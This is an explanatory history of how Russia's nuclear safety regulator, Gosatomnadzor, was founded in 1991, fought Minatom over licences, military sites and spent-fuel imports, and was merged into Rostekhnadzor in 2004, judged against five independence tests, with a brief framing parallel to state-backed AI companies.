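# Russia's nuclear regulator after 1991 and the making of Rosatom

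## What is an independent nuclear regulator, and what did Russia start with in 1991?

Rosatom is Russia's state nuclear corporation. It builds and runs the country's nuclear power plants, sells reactors abroad, makes Russia's nuclear weapons and holds some of the state's powers over nuclear safety. A federal law of December 2007 created it to replace a government agency, which had replaced a ministry three years earlier. Rostekhnadzor inspects Rosatom's civilian reactors. It is a general inspectorate that also covers mines, oil and gas fields and chemical plants. It took on the nuclear work in 2004, when it absorbed Gosatomnadzor, the separate nuclear regulator that Russia founded as the Soviet Union broke up.

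The case is relevant outside the nuclear industry because one organisation now runs a dangerous technology, sells it and holds part of the control over its safety. Governments that own, direct or favour a leading AI company may face a similar choice.

### A regulator's work at one reactor

A nuclear regulator is the public body that licenses nuclear sites, inspects them and can order them to stop operating, but does not run them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations body that sets nuclear safety standards and sends review teams to states that invite them. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the main treaty on the safety of power reactors, gives prime responsibility for a plant to the licence holder. The regulator checks the licence holder's work, and does much of this checking before the reactor produces any electricity.

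Unit 1 of the Kursk II plant, in western Russia about 60 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, recently went through the whole process. The process starts with national safety requirements that apply to every plant, so the builder knows in advance what it has to prove. Licences follow, and can cover siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and dismantling. A siting licence permits little. The one Rostekhnadzor granted for the plant's third unit allowed only preparatory work, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Kursk II gets approval from Rostekhnadzor*. Construction of unit 1 began in 2018.

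Each major licence requires a safety review. The company that wants to build or run the reactor submits an analysis of what could go wrong and how the design would limit the harm, and the regulator's experts check it for flaws. Regulators often rely on a technical support organisation, an institute of specialists who review safety documents on their behalf. Rostekhnadzor's is the Scientific and Engineering Centre for Nuclear and Radiation Safety, or SEC NRS. The Convention requires safety assessments throughout a plant's life, and operators have to report significant incidents to the regulator promptly.

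Inspection takes place on site. At Kursk II's first unit, Rostekhnadzor first had to approve the start of pilot operation. World Nuclear News' *Kursk II's first unit reaches 40% capacity* describes how the operator then raised the power in steps, with tests at each level and the regulator overseeing every stage. The unit joined the grid in December 2025. Rostekhnadzor gave its final approval on 27 April 2026, after more than 1,500 tests of systems and equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *Kursk II's first VVER-TOI 'has generated 2 billion kWh'*. Once Rostekhnadzor has confirmed that a unit complies with its safety and design documents, Rosatom itself issues the permit for commercial operation, as World Nuclear News' *First new Kursk unit 'ready for commercial operation'* noted. Rosatom therefore gives the last permission for its own reactors, an unusual arrangement that goes back to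 the powers the state gave it in 2007.

The regulator's remaining power is to stop a plant from operating, and its other powers depend on this one. Article 7 of the Convention requires each state to ban the operation of a plant without a licence and to provide for suspending, modifying or revoking licences. If an inspector reports a cracked pipe and the operator disagrees, the report matters only because the regulator can shut the reactor down.

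### Why states separate promotion from regulation

Shutting a reactor down is expensive. At full power, a 1,250-megawatt unit, the size of the one at Kursk, produces 30 million kilowatt-hours a day, so its owner loses 210 million kilowatt-hours of output if an inspector keeps it closed for a week. An organisation with a promotional role, meaning one that builds, runs, sells or expands a technology, gains from early start-up and high output. Its losses from a delay are certain and immediate, while the accident that the delay might prevent is unlikely in any given year, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on people who live nearby. An official responsible for both output and safety has to make this trade-off alone, and outsiders may never learn of it. Giving the two jobs to different bodies doesn't remove the conflict, but someone then has to overrule the safety body to run a reactor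 it considers doubtful.

There is a real argument on the other side. The promoter usually employs the best engineers and knows its own plants better than any outsider, so a regulator at a distance from them may check the paperwork and miss the fault. Most nuclear states have decided that this problem is easier to fix, by giving the regulator its own specialists, than the conflict of interest is. (The United States broke up its combined Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly for this reason.)

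Article 8 of the Convention turns this view into two obligations. A state must give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It must also ensure an "effective separation between the functions of the regulatory body" and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Because this requirement covers only functions, a regulator and a promoter may still answer to the same prime minister or president, and at some level of government they nearly always do.

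The IAEA's own safety standard, *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1), issued in 2010 and revised in 2016, goes somewhat further. It requires the regulator to be "effectively independent in its safety related decision making" and functionally separate from bodies whose interests could unduly influence it. A regulator with its own building and budget line would not meet this requirement if the ministry could reverse a licence decision with a telephone call.

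Neither text provides many means of enforcement. Russia signed the Convention in September 1994, and it had 95 parties in April 2024 (IAEA 2024). Each party reports on its own compliance, and the others discuss the report at a review meeting, where the debates are confidential. States that disagree about what an article means must consult one another, but the Convention sets out no further steps if they still disagree. In practice, a government can say for many years that its regulator is effectively separate, and other governments can do little more than ask questions.

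### The five tests

More concrete questions are therefore useful for judging a particular regulator. These five draw on the two IAEA texts and in places go beyond them.

1. Is the regulator separate from the promoter? Article 8 and GSR Part 1 both require this.
2. Can it stop work? This comes from Article 7, with its suspension and revocation of licences.
3. Does it have its own money and experts? Article 8 requires only that resources be adequate. The word "own" is stricter, because a regulator that borrows its specialists from the industry could have enough of them and still depend on the industry's goodwill.
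4. Can it enter every site? Article 7 requires inspection and GSR Part 1 calls for free access by inspectors, but Articles 2 and 3 confine the Convention to land-based civil power plants. Extending the question to weapons factories and naval yards is an addition.
5. Can it publish what it finds? The Convention has no such rule, and Article 27 protects a state's right to keep national security information secret. GSR Part 1 asks regulators to inform the public about risks and about their decisions. Freedom to publish findings that the promoter or the government would prefer to keep quiet is an addition.

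The two additions matter more for Russia than for a country with only civilian reactors, because a large part of the Russian nuclear industry has always been military and secret. Both IAEA texts came after the institutions that Russia set up in 1991 and 1992. They can be used to judge those institutions, but the founders were not breaking any treaty if they fell short.

### What Russia inherited

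The promoting side grew out of the Soviet bomb programme. A special directorate ran the programme from 1945 until 1953, when it passed to the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building, whose name did not reveal its nuclear work. By the 1970s and 1980s the ministry's organisations and enterprises employed more than 1.5 million people, according to a history from MGIMO, the Moscow university for diplomats. In 1989 the government merged it with a younger ministry for nuclear power, which put one minister in charge of both warheads and power stations. (Some accounts put the merger in 1986.) Weapons work took place in fenced and guarded closed cities, where the KGB kept the staff under heavy surveillance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)*. The ministry's Russian successor remained secretive. When researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation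 Studies (2008), an American institute, began to study it in 1999, no definitive account of its internal workings existed in open sources, and they called it a "black box".

The regulating side was much younger and had started out inside the ministry. In the 1960s the inspectors of Soviet nuclear plants came from the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building itself, the Health Ministry and a reactor institute in Obninsk. Rostekhnadzor's *History* dates the first specialised state committee for nuclear power safety, Gosatomenergonadzor, to July 1983. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA 2010) gives the same year, describes the committee as independent and adds that the government strengthened it after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. *About centre*, the history published by the expert centre SEC NRS, instead dates the committee to a government resolution of February 1987. But the resolution's title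 refers to enhancing supervision, which suggests that supervision already existed. If the earlier date is right, as seems likely, the Soviet Union had a regulator outside the nuclear ministry for almost three years before Chernobyl, and this did not prevent the accident. The clearest gain from the 1987 reform was expertise, as the committee founded the centre that became SEC NRS in May of that year. In 1989 the government merged the committee with the inspectorate for industry and mining, an arrangement that Russia undid in 1991 and returned to in 2004.

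The plants themselves were in trouble. The Nuclear Society of Russia's *Ядерная энергетика России через этапы становления и развития эксплуатирующей организации* (2022), a history of the company that operates them, describes unprecedented economic difficulties in 1992 and broken links with the factories that had supplied the plants, while the clean-up after Chernobyl was still going on. President Boris Yeltsin created that company, Rosenergoatom, by decree on 7 September 1992, according to *Rosenergoatom*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group. The company took on every Russian nuclear plant except Leningrad, which kept its own operator. The ministry above it was also short of money. When the first minister, Viktor Mikhailov, resigned in 1998, a source close to the ministry said it was because he was "tired" of the constant battle for funds, according to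 Nuclear Engineering International's *Changes at Minatom for Mikhailov and Adamov*. These shortages made the new regulator's job harder, because plants without spare parts or cash need more inspection and their managers are least able to afford a shutdown.

### The founding of Gosatomnadzor and Minatom

Russia created its nuclear regulator while it was still a republic of the Soviet Union, the RSFSR. On 31 August 1991, ten days after the failed coup in Moscow, Yeltsin signed edict No. 110, *О реорганизации органов государственного надзора за ядерной и радиационной безопасностью* (President of the RSFSR, 1991), which turned a month-old committee on radiation safety into Gosatomnadzor. The new body was responsible for regulating and supervising nuclear materials and nuclear energy, for radiation protection, for the physical protection of nuclear materials and for safeguards against their spread.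 Industrial and mining safety went to a different committee. Yeltsin gave Russian sovereignty as one of his reasons, and creating Gosatomnadzor was in part a way to bring Soviet offices, buildings and institutes under Russian control.

On 3 December 1991 Yeltsin, as President of the RSFSR, moved Gosatomnadzor directly under the presidency with a second edict, *О реорганизации государственного надзора за ядерной и радиационной безопасностью в РСФСР* (1991). Its stated purpose was to raise the status of state supervision. Vice-President Alexander Rutskoi was to oversee the committee, and Yuri Vishnevsky became its chairman. Vishnevsky had already led the agency since August, according to the dates in FBIS's *Directory of RF Defense Related Agencies and Personnel* (2002), a reference work from the US government's foreign media monitoring service, and he was still in charge in 2002. Gosatomnadzor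 also received the Soviet inspectorate's staff posts, funds and premises on Russian territory, along with SEC NRS.

Russia created Minatom, the Ministry of Atomic Energy, on 29 January 1992. It took over the functions and staff of the Soviet ministry in Russia, along with about 80% of its enterprises, including nine nuclear power plants with 28 power units. Mikhailov led it from March. *Russia's atomic tsar*, a 1997 Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, lists his responsibilities as making and dismantling warheads, producing weapons material and running the whole weapons complex. He also pushed hard to sell commercial nuclear technology to Iran.

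The two bodies therefore had separate lines of command. Gosatomnadzor reported to the President. Minatom was part of the government under the prime minister, who nominated its minister for the President to appoint. Neither body could give the other orders, and only the President had authority over both.

Minatom nevertheless kept a good deal of safety work. Its later statute, the Russian Government's *On the Russian Federation Ministry of Atomic Energy* (1997), lists the nuclear, radiation and fire safety of the ministry's own enterprises first among its tasks. Every operator has to look after its own plants, but the ministry also helped write the safety standards, took part in issuing licences, decided which of its subordinate enterprises were fit to operate a reactor, and was responsible for the "formulation of public opinion" on the safety of nuclear sites. A strict separation would have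 given these additional duties to Gosatomnadzor or to no agency.

On the five tests, Gosatomnadzor began well on separation and reasonably well on expertise. Its money came from the state budget of a bankrupt country. The August 1991 edict made no exception for military sites, but inspectors' access to them was soon disputed. Neither edict mentioned publishing anything or spelled out a power to suspend a licence or close a plant. Gosatomnadzor got a fuller statute in June 1992, again by presidential order, and parliament did not pass a law on nuclear energy until 1995. A regulator that depends on presidential orders is in a strong position against a ministry as long as the President supports it, but the President can also remove its powers by order.

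### Names and dates up to 2007

The regulating and promoting sides both changed their names several times. The dates for the regulators come mainly from Rostekhnadzor and FBIS, and JAEA (2009) covers the last part of the promoting side's history.

The promoting side:

- 1989 to January 1992: Ministry of Atomic Power and Industry of the USSR
- January 1992 to March 2004: Minatom
- March 2004 to December 2007: Federal Atomic Energy Agency, which Russians also called Rosatom, although it was an ordinary government agency
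- From December 2007: Rosatom, the state corporation

The regulating side:

- June 1989 to 1991: Gospromatomnadzor of the USSR, for industrial and nuclear safety together
- August 1991 to March 2004: Gosatomnadzor, under four official names, the last of them from November 1992; some English sources call it GAN
- March to May 2004: Federal Nuclear Supervision Service, which was Gosatomnadzor renamed
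- From 20 May 2004: Rostekhnadzor, for environmental, industrial and nuclear safety together

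## What did Gosatomnadzor and the nuclear ministry fight over between 1991 and 2003?

Gosatomnadzor depended on the President, and in its first years Boris Yeltsin supported it, at least on paper. It spent the next decade fighting Minatom and the Defence Ministry over access to military sites, licences for particular plants, a plan to import spent nuclear fuel and, in the end, whether it should license anything at all. Yuri Vishnevsky ran the agency until the government retired him in June 2003. Many accounts of these disputes come from reporters at Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group that openly took Gosatomnadzor's side. Their reports are useful on decrees and licences, but their claims about motives often rest on anonymous sources.

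### Military sites

On 31 December 1991 Yeltsin ordered Gosatomnadzor to oversee the safety of all nuclear materials and nuclear energy, military as well as peaceful. He repeated the order in June 1992 and September 1993. In *Defense Ministry Oversees Itself*, Filonov (1996), who had commanded a unit that handled nuclear weapons, wrote that Yeltsin had to repeat it because senior Defence Ministry officials had not complied. As a result, the regulator couldn't use its mandate for years.

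Gosatomnadzor had prepared for the work by setting up a department for the safety of nuclear weapons under General Anatoly Tikhankin. He had spent 37 years in the 12th Chief Administration, the Defence Ministry directorate in charge of those weapons, and in units under it. His staff were senior officers from the same directorate and from nuclear units elsewhere in the armed forces.

Colonel-General Yevgeny Maslin, head of the 12th Chief Administration, published the military's objections in December 1995, and Filonov answered them two months later. Maslin wrote that the civilian agency's staff lacked experience, though their backgrounds suggested otherwise. He also complained that the agency wanted to inspect without taking responsibility for what went wrong. Filonov replied that nobody blames the boiler inspectorate when workers misuse a gas cylinder and it explodes. Maslin also argued that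 no outside body oversaw American nuclear weapons, and that a commission under the prime minister already dealt with Russia's. According to Kudrik (2000), a Bellona reporter, military inspectors told the President that civilians in submarine bases would make state secrets harder to protect.

Some of these arguments had merit. Officials did have a duty to guard secrets, although officers who had spent their careers with warheads presumably knew most of them already. Filonov agreed that Russia had too many kinds of inspectors, but he would have cut the military ones because they were checking their own ministry. He rejected the comparison with the United States, writing that American officers did not go unpaid for months and gather mushrooms to feed their families.

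Yeltsin sided with the military. His directive No. 350-rp of 26 July 1995 transferred oversight of the Defence Ministry's nuclear weapons and reactors from Gosatomnadzor to an inspectorate inside that ministry. Kudrik at one point dates the loss to September 1993, and Nuclear Engineering International dates it to October 1994, but the directive's number and date, and Vishnevsky's reaction soon afterwards, make July 1995 much more likely. At a news conference in September 1995, Vishnevsky said he was especially worried about how the military stored and transported submarine reactor fuel, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Watchdog Worried* (1995). He had reason to worry, since Filonov mentions thefts of reactor fuel rods from the Northern Fleet and wrote that people who worked with radioactive materials had committed all the known thefts of them. Early in 1996 Aleksandr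 Kanygin, the head of a regional inspectorate, said the army was moving nuclear materials through heavily populated areas without any oversight, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Amid Concern Over Army's Role*.

The shipyards that dismantled old nuclear submarines belonged to a ministry for military industry, not to the navy or Minatom, so Gosatomnadzor's inspectors stayed on there after 1995. In July 1997 new licensing rules excluded "nuclear power installations of military application", and the inspections stopped, according to Kudrik (1997). The Defence Ministry's inspectorate asked for the power to license military installations, but the Justice Ministry refused because the inspectorate lacked the competence. This left no agency able to license them. On advice from Moscow, Gosatomnadzor's chief inspector at the Nerpa yard told managers to apply to his agency anyway.

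Vishnevsky expected to get this work back. In 1998 the government made Minatom responsible for keeping the laid-up submarines afloat and removing their fuel, as Bellona (1998) reported. In May 1999 Vishnevsky told Parthasarathy (1999), an Indian nuclear regulator who interviewed him in Vienna, that the programme would come under Gosatomnadzor once it had moved to the civilian ministry. Instead, later that year Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, signed Decree 1007, which ended Gosatomnadzor's licensing of nuclear materials for defence purposes, including those in military reactors, according to Alimov (2002). A further decree, of 20 June 2000, gave Minatom the right to license military-related nuclear work, so the ministry now licensed part of its own operations.

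### The 1995 law and the fights over licences

On the civilian side, Gosatomnadzor gained legal powers in the same years. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted the Law on the Use of Atomic Energy (170-FZ) on 20 October 1995. Vishnevsky had helped draft it while he was a member of parliament. The Russian Federation's *Federal Law No.170 of 21 November 1995* (1995) separates the management of nuclear energy and the regulation of its safety into two systems, so the regulator's role no longer rested on presidential orders alone.

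The law still allowed the President to take decisions on nuclear safety himself. Its list of principles did not include the regulator's independence, which parliament added only in 2011. The law also excluded nuclear weapons and military reactors, which "other Federal laws" would govern (English text from Argonne National Laboratory). Five years later parliament had not passed those laws, and the Defence Ministry was regulating its own sites by decree.

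Licensing needed detailed rules as well as a law, and the rules took almost two more years. In the meantime civilian operators worked under temporary permits from Gosatomnadzor. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed the rules, Decree 865, in July 1997. They gave Gosatomnadzor the right to license the design, construction and operation of nuclear installations, the handling of radioactive waste, and nuclear research. A licence lasted three years, and the agency could refuse or revoke one for breaches of safety regulations.

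Kudrik (2000) describes three cases in which Gosatomnadzor used these powers against important sites. In 1997 it suspended the licence of the country's only working plant for reprocessing spent fuel, which means dissolving it to recover uranium and plutonium. The plant was part of the Mayak complex in the Urals. Minatom lobbied successfully against the suspension, and reprocessing never stopped. In 1999 Gosatomnadzor refused to license two old plutonium-producing reactors at Seversk, the closed city formerly called Tomsk-7, where a reprocessing tank had exploded in 1993. The reactors kept running without a licence. In spring 2000 Gosatomnadzor withdrew the licence of the Izhora works near St Petersburg to make casks for storing and transporting spent fuel, because it had found faults in the design. The casks were part of a foreign-funded international project that the Defence Ministry and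 a Minatom company managed on the Russian side.

The decree of June 2000 ended the disputes over Seversk and Izhora by removing both from Gosatomnadzor's control. Alimov thinks Decree 1007 had probably removed the Seversk reactors from the regulator's control the year before. By November Izhora was producing the casks in series. Kudrik does not report Minatom's technical answer about the design, so it's hard to say who was right, and Gosatomnadzor may have been too strict. The decree gave licensing to a ministry that wanted the project to go ahead, but it didn't settle whether the casks were safe.

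### Staff, money and inspections

Vishnevsky put Gosatomnadzor's staff at a little over 1,000 in 1999, four or five times as many as the Soviet regulator had before Chernobyl. They worked in Moscow and seven regions, and each nuclear power plant had a resident team of five inspectors. The agency hired mid-career people with industry experience. Vishnevsky told Parthasarathy that they joined because the government job was stable, it offered some retirement advantages and the work interested them.

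Minatom had 556,000 employees in more than 150 organisations and a budget of about $3 billion a year, according to *The Russian Federation's Ministry of Atomic Energy* (Johnson, 2000). It had roughly 500 employees for every one at Gosatomnadzor. Regulators are always much smaller than the industries they oversee, and some of Minatom's employees made weapons, which was outside Gosatomnadzor's remit. Even so, the ministry could put far more people and money into any argument with the regulator.

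Applicants paid for the safety reviews of their own plants, which saved the regulator money. SEC NRS, the agency's expert centre, could hire outside specialists on contract. Vishnevsky liked to give a question to one institute and have another check the answer. This made sensible use of scarce expertise, but some of the institutes he named belonged to Minatom, so part of the regulator's technical advice came from the ministry it regulated.

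The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also supported Gosatomnadzor's work on protecting and accounting for nuclear materials after agreements in autumn 1993 (NRC 1998), and several European Union programmes gave the agency direct support. It was still short of money for basic tasks. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 1998 that Gosatomnadzor had not managed a proper inventory of Russia's nuclear materials, partly because it lacked funds and partly because the military opposed one. Minatom was the coordinator of the federal safety programme for 2000 to 2006, according to the Russian Federation Government's *Russian Federal Target Program on Nuclear and Radiation Safety in Russia* (2000).

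The inspection results for 2002 suggest that Gosatomnadzor inspected often but had little power to fine. NTI's *Russia Nuclear Power Development Chronology* (2008) lists 11,449 inspections and 12,294 citations for violations that year. Operators missed the deadline for correcting only 157 violations, so they seem to have taken routine findings seriously. Gosatomnadzor fined 44 officials about $1,800 in total, or some $41 each, and 13 organisations about $13,300 in total, or roughly $1,000 each. These fines were probably too small to persuade a plant manager to shut down a reactor.

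Gosatomnadzor's most important sanction was suspending or withdrawing licences. It suspended 47 in 2002, up from 29 the year before, but withdrew only two, down from nine. These totals cover every kind of licence holder, and power plants accounted for less than a quarter of the inspections, so the figures are weak evidence of how the agency treated reactors. It was willing to report problems at nuclear plants. In early 2004 it still rated their physical protection as unsatisfactory, even though the number of violations its inspectors found had fallen from 324 in 2002 to 175 in 2003.

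### Spent fuel from abroad

Minatom's interest in foreign spent fuel grew out of the unpaid bills of the 1990s. In 1996 customers owed Russia's nuclear plants 6,200 billion roubles, and the national grid company paid cash for only 1.5% of the electricity it bought from them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The plants fell behind on wages, and their operators marched and went on strike. Minatom found $350 million for safety upgrades at power plants that year. It found only $20 million for radioactive waste, when it needed at least $50 million a year, Bellona (1997) reported. Exports brought in $2 billion. The state was not going to close the gap, so Minatom's claim that safety depended on earning more abroad was a serious argument.

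Spent fuel, which is fuel removed from a reactor after use, is intensely radioactive, and many countries would pay to have someone else take it. But a 1991 Russian environmental law banned the import of radioactive materials for storage or burial, as Chuen explains in *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel*. Minatom could import spent fuel for reprocessing, but from 1995 it had to send the resulting waste back, except under old contracts with countries where the Soviet Union had helped to build reactors.

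The ministry wanted to import up to 20,000 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel by 2020, and the plan's supporters forecast earnings of more than $20 billion. They had already allocated $7 billion to environmental programmes, $7 billion to new storage and reprocessing technology, $3.5 billion to the federal budget and $2.5 billion to renovating nuclear enterprises. Minatom also expected the service to help it sell reactors, because buyers such as India and China would want to send their spent fuel back. It predicted that natural uranium would largely run out within a century, which would make reprocessed fuel valuable. It also argued that concentrating spent fuel in one country would reduce the risk of nuclear weapons spreading.

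Vishnevsky publicly attacked both the plan and the minister behind it, Yevgeny Adamov. "Do not believe a single word Adamov says," he told the newspaper *Segodnya* in November 2000, predicting that Minatom would absorb the money or someone would steal it. The two also disagreed about the cost of extending reactors' lives. Twelve of Russia's 29 reactors were due to start closing in 2002, and the ministry wanted to keep them running by spending $70 to $90 per kilowatt on upgrades, or at most $90 million for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Gosatomnadzor thought safe operation would take $200 to $300 per kilowatt, or at least $200 million for a reactor of that size.

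Opponents of the imports collected about 2.56 million signatures for a referendum. The authorities rejected 800,000 of them, some for errors as small as a wrong abbreviation in a street name, which left fewer than the 2 million required. The Duma approved the import bills at first reading in December 2000. According to Bellona, it postponed the second reading the following March, when polls showed as many as 90% of Russians opposed imports and the presidential administration had become less enthusiastic about the idea. President Putin dismissed Adamov that month, and Alexander Rumyantsev took over the ministry and the import plan.

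After a short delay, Putin signed three laws on 10 July 2001. The first amended the environmental law to allow imports of spent fuel for "technical storage" and reprocessing. The second added definitions of new and irradiated fuel assemblies to Law 170-FZ, and the third provided for environmental programmes funded by the import income. Minatom and the treasury were to share the proceeds, according to Physics Today's *Russia Banks on Importing Nuclear Waste* (2001).

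Vishnevsky continued to object in a letter to Rumyantsev, which Greenpeace leaked. He wrote that Mayak was still illegally dumping liquid radioactive waste into nearby reservoirs and that the law did not allow such a plant to store imported fuel. He also found that Minatom had miscalculated the profits and made flawed claims about the safety of its transport containers. At a press conference, Rumyantsev said he was "in complete contradiction" with the regulator, but he talked about the storage he planned at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia instead of answering the points about Mayak (Digges 2002, *Minatom's Starry-Eyed Import Plans Defy Safety Imperatives and Business Sense*).

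The regulator had the stronger technical argument. Its deputy head, Dmitriev, wrote in *Current Status of Government Regulation* (2005) that Mayak's plant was 25 years old, had worn-out equipment and was reprocessing no more than 150 tonnes a year. At that rate, reprocessing 20,000 tonnes would take more than 130 years. Minatom planned to store the fuel for decades first and to finish a second reprocessing plant, but storage was also scarce. The existing store at Zheleznogorsk could hold 6,000 tonnes and was 57% full. Dmitriev warned that if Minatom filled the rest with foreign fuel, Russia's own power plants could run out of room for their spent fuel and have to stop.

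The forecast income also looked doubtful. Rumyantsev, trying to be cautious, imagined earning $1 billion from 2,000 tonnes. At that price, 20,000 tonnes would bring in $10 billion, half of what Minatom's supporters had already allocated. Nikolai Shingarev, a senior Minatom official, expected no major imports for five to seven years and thought the reprocessing industry would first need $3.4 billion in investment.

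Gosatomnadzor lost the political fight over importing foreign spent fuel, but the import business never developed. The United States controlled about 80% of the potential imports because it had supplied the original fuel, and it would consent only if Russia ended its nuclear projects in Iran. In 2006 the Federal Atomic Energy Agency, Minatom's successor, gave in to public pressure and announced that it would not import foreign-origin fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rosatom confirms it will not bring foreign-origin spent fuel to Russia* (2011). Vishnevsky's criticism probably helped the campaigners, who could quote the state's own regulator, but American policy and public opinion seem to have mattered more.

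### The attempt to take away licensing

In autumn 2000 Minatom's allies tried to strip Gosatomnadzor of its main power, civilian licensing. Robert Nigmatulin, a Duma deputy whose brother Bulat was a deputy minister of atomic energy, proposed an amendment to Law 170-FZ that would transfer this power to Minatom. According to Alimov, the ministry argued that the body responsible for creating the nuclear system and making it work should also hold most of the controls over it. This argument leaves out the conflict of interest that separate regulators exist to address, though it follows a recognisable management principle and the transfer would have reduced overlap among inspectors.

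In December 2000, nuclear safety experts from the Group of Seven wrote to the Russian government that the plan violated a 1996 international treaty, according to Nikiforov (2001). They presumably meant Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996. Russia replied that the amendment would confirm the priority it gave to safety.

Bellona's reporters thought the bill was almost certain to pass, but it did not. Nigmatulin and three other deputies put forward a separate licensing bill in 2001, but by April 2002 two of the four had withdrawn their names and the cabinet had given it a negative opinion. Gosatomnadzor expected a Duma committee to stop it. Although the ministry won most of its fights over individual sites, Gosatomnadzor was still issuing civilian licences in mid-2003. One plausible reason is that the European Union's nuclear safety programmes in Russia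 required the agency's involvement, so taking away its licensing powers could have put European aid at risk.

### Vishnevsky's removal

Mayak caused one more confrontation. Its reprocessing licence expired at the end of 2002, and in January 2003 Vishnevsky refused to renew it because the plant was still discharging radioactive waste into nearby waters. This time reprocessing apparently did stop. Mayak got its licence back within three months, after Minatom had promised, as it had before, to look into other ways of disposing of the waste. (Dmitriev lists a Mayak reprocessing licence dated 14 February 2002. If that is a misprint for 2003, the stoppage lasted only about six weeks.)

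On 23 June 2003 Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov signed Decree No. 838, which retired Vishnevsky because he had reached the age limit of 60. The decree took four days to reach Vishnevsky, according to Digges (2003). Kasyanov replaced him with Andrei Malyshev, a 44-year-old deputy minister of atomic energy responsible for building power plants. Malyshev had earlier run the company that built Russian reactors abroad.

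Vishnevsky was indeed 60, but The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Watchdog Chief's Vow* reported that most observers had expected the government to extend his term, and that the head of Minatom's international department had stayed in his post until 68. A bill to raise the limit to 65 had already passed its first reading in the Duma. Age had also been the official reason for removing another awkward official, the former minister Viktor Mikhailov, whom Putin dismissed as first deputy minister in 1999. Johnson found this highly suspect, because other senior Minatom officials of the same age or older kept their jobs.

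Critics believed that Vishnevsky had gone too far in opposing the ministry. The liberal party Yabloko argued in *The last professional resigns from management of the nuclear power sector* (2003) that he had lost his job for insisting on Russian law and IAEA requirements, and found it odd that the prime minister had dismissed a presidential appointee while Putin was abroad. An anonymous Kremlin source told Digges (2003), in a follow-up later in July, that the Mayak refusal had been the last straw and that Kasyanov had drafted a letter calling Vishnevsky unfit for the post. Kasyanov's office would not comment on his role. Andrei Kislov, a department head at Gosatomnadzor and a close associate of Vishnevsky, denied on the record that there had been any backstairs politics. When a reporter asked about Mayak, he said only that he did not think it had played a "decisive role".

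The age limit let the government remove Vishnevsky without giving another reason, but it doesn't explain why the government enforced the limit in his case. The critics' explanation fits the timing and the choice of successor better. The claims about who arranged his removal, and about Kasyanov's letter, come from unnamed people and are unproven.

Malyshev answered the critics in his first interview. He told The Moscow Times that even at the ministry he had believed the safety regulator "should be independent", and that it now was. He thought his years in design and construction gave him the expertise for the job. He promised to judge each project to import spent fuel against the legal criteria.

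Malyshev's opponents soon pointed to one of the agency's first decisions under him, a five-year licence extension for the oldest reactor at the Kola plant in the Arctic. The reactor had just reached the end of its design life. The extension is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because Gosatomnadzor had already licensed similar extensions for two reactors at Novovoronezh under Vishnevsky, and its experts must have done most of the work on Kola before Malyshev arrived. But his appointment did create a clear conflict of interest, since he would be judging plants and projects he had recently worked to promote.

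In 2005 prosecutors charged Vishnevsky with theft, alleging that he had failed to return $1.6 million from a Gosatomnadzor subcontractor to the state budget. His lawyer said he had receipts showing the money had gone back to the agency's account, Bellona (2005) reported. A search did not find the outcome of the case.

### Gosatomnadzor on the five tests

The ratings below compare the agency in 1994, before it lost authority over the military sites and before Russia had a nuclear law, with the agency in the second half of 2003, after Malyshev took over.

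| Test | 1994 | Late 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the promoter? | Yes. It reported to the President. | Partly. It was still a separate agency, but its head came straight from Minatom. |
| Able to stop work? | Weakly. Parliament had not yet passed a nuclear law. | Partly. It suspended dozens of licences a year but could rarely stop an important site for long. |
| Own money and experts? | Partly. It had its own expert centre but little money. | Partly. It had more than 1,000 staff and charged for reviews, but borrowed experts from the industry. |
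| Able to enter every site? | On paper only. The Defence Ministry kept its inspectors out. | No. The law excluded weapons and military reactors. |
| Able to publish its findings? | Partly. No edict guaranteed it, but its annual reports were not yet restricted. | Partly. It gave figures to the press but had restricted its annual reports. |

The second rating for 2003 is the most debatable. On paper Gosatomnadzor could do far more than in 1994, and the stoppage at Mayak suggests that it could sometimes close even a site Minatom cared about. But the suspension of 1997 had no effect, the Seversk reactors ran without a licence, and the government moved the Izhora casks out of Gosatomnadzor's jurisdiction. These cases suggest that Gosatomnadzor could reliably stop only unimportant work, which meets only the easier part of the test.

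Gosatomnadzor's record on publication is also hard to judge. Kudrik (2000) reports that from 1996 it marked its annual reports for internal use only, which officials justified by the need to guard state secrets. They did have new rules to follow. Law 170-FZ promised access to nuclear information except for state secrets, and nine days after the law's date Yeltsin approved a new list of those secrets, the President of the Russian Federation's *List of Information Considered Among State Secrets* (1995). Yet the regulator still sent monthly safety summaries to the main Russian news agencies, and Vishnevsky invited Greenpeace to discuss safety. Much of this openness depended on him personally, and neither the 1991 edicts nor the 1995 law obliged his successor to be as outspoken.

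## How did the nuclear regulator become part of Rostekhnadzor in 2004?

Andrei Malyshev had run Gosatomnadzor for less than nine months when President Putin reorganised the whole federal government. Between March and July 2004 the regulator was renamed, placed under a ministry, removed from it and merged with the inspectorates for industry and the environment. Putin made the main changes by edict, so parliament had no vote on them.

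### Ministries, services and agencies

Dmitry Kozak, a senior official on the government staff who had managed Putin's re-election campaign, designed the reform. He had only a few weeks to reorganize the executive branch, according to *The 2004 Russian Government Reforms* (Chuen 2008), an analysis written in July 2004 while the changes were still under way. To cut waste and duplication, Kozak sorted federal bodies into three kinds. Ministries would make policy and write rules, services would inspect and enforce, and agencies would manage state property and provide public services.

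Putin enacted this scheme on 9 March 2004 in Edict 314. The edict dissolved 24 federal bodies and created 42, according to Garant's legal digest *Monitoring of the Federal Legislation dated 10.03.2004* (2004). Ministries could not normally carry out inspections or manage state property themselves. This appears to suit nuclear safety quite well, because the body that owns the reactors does not inspect them.

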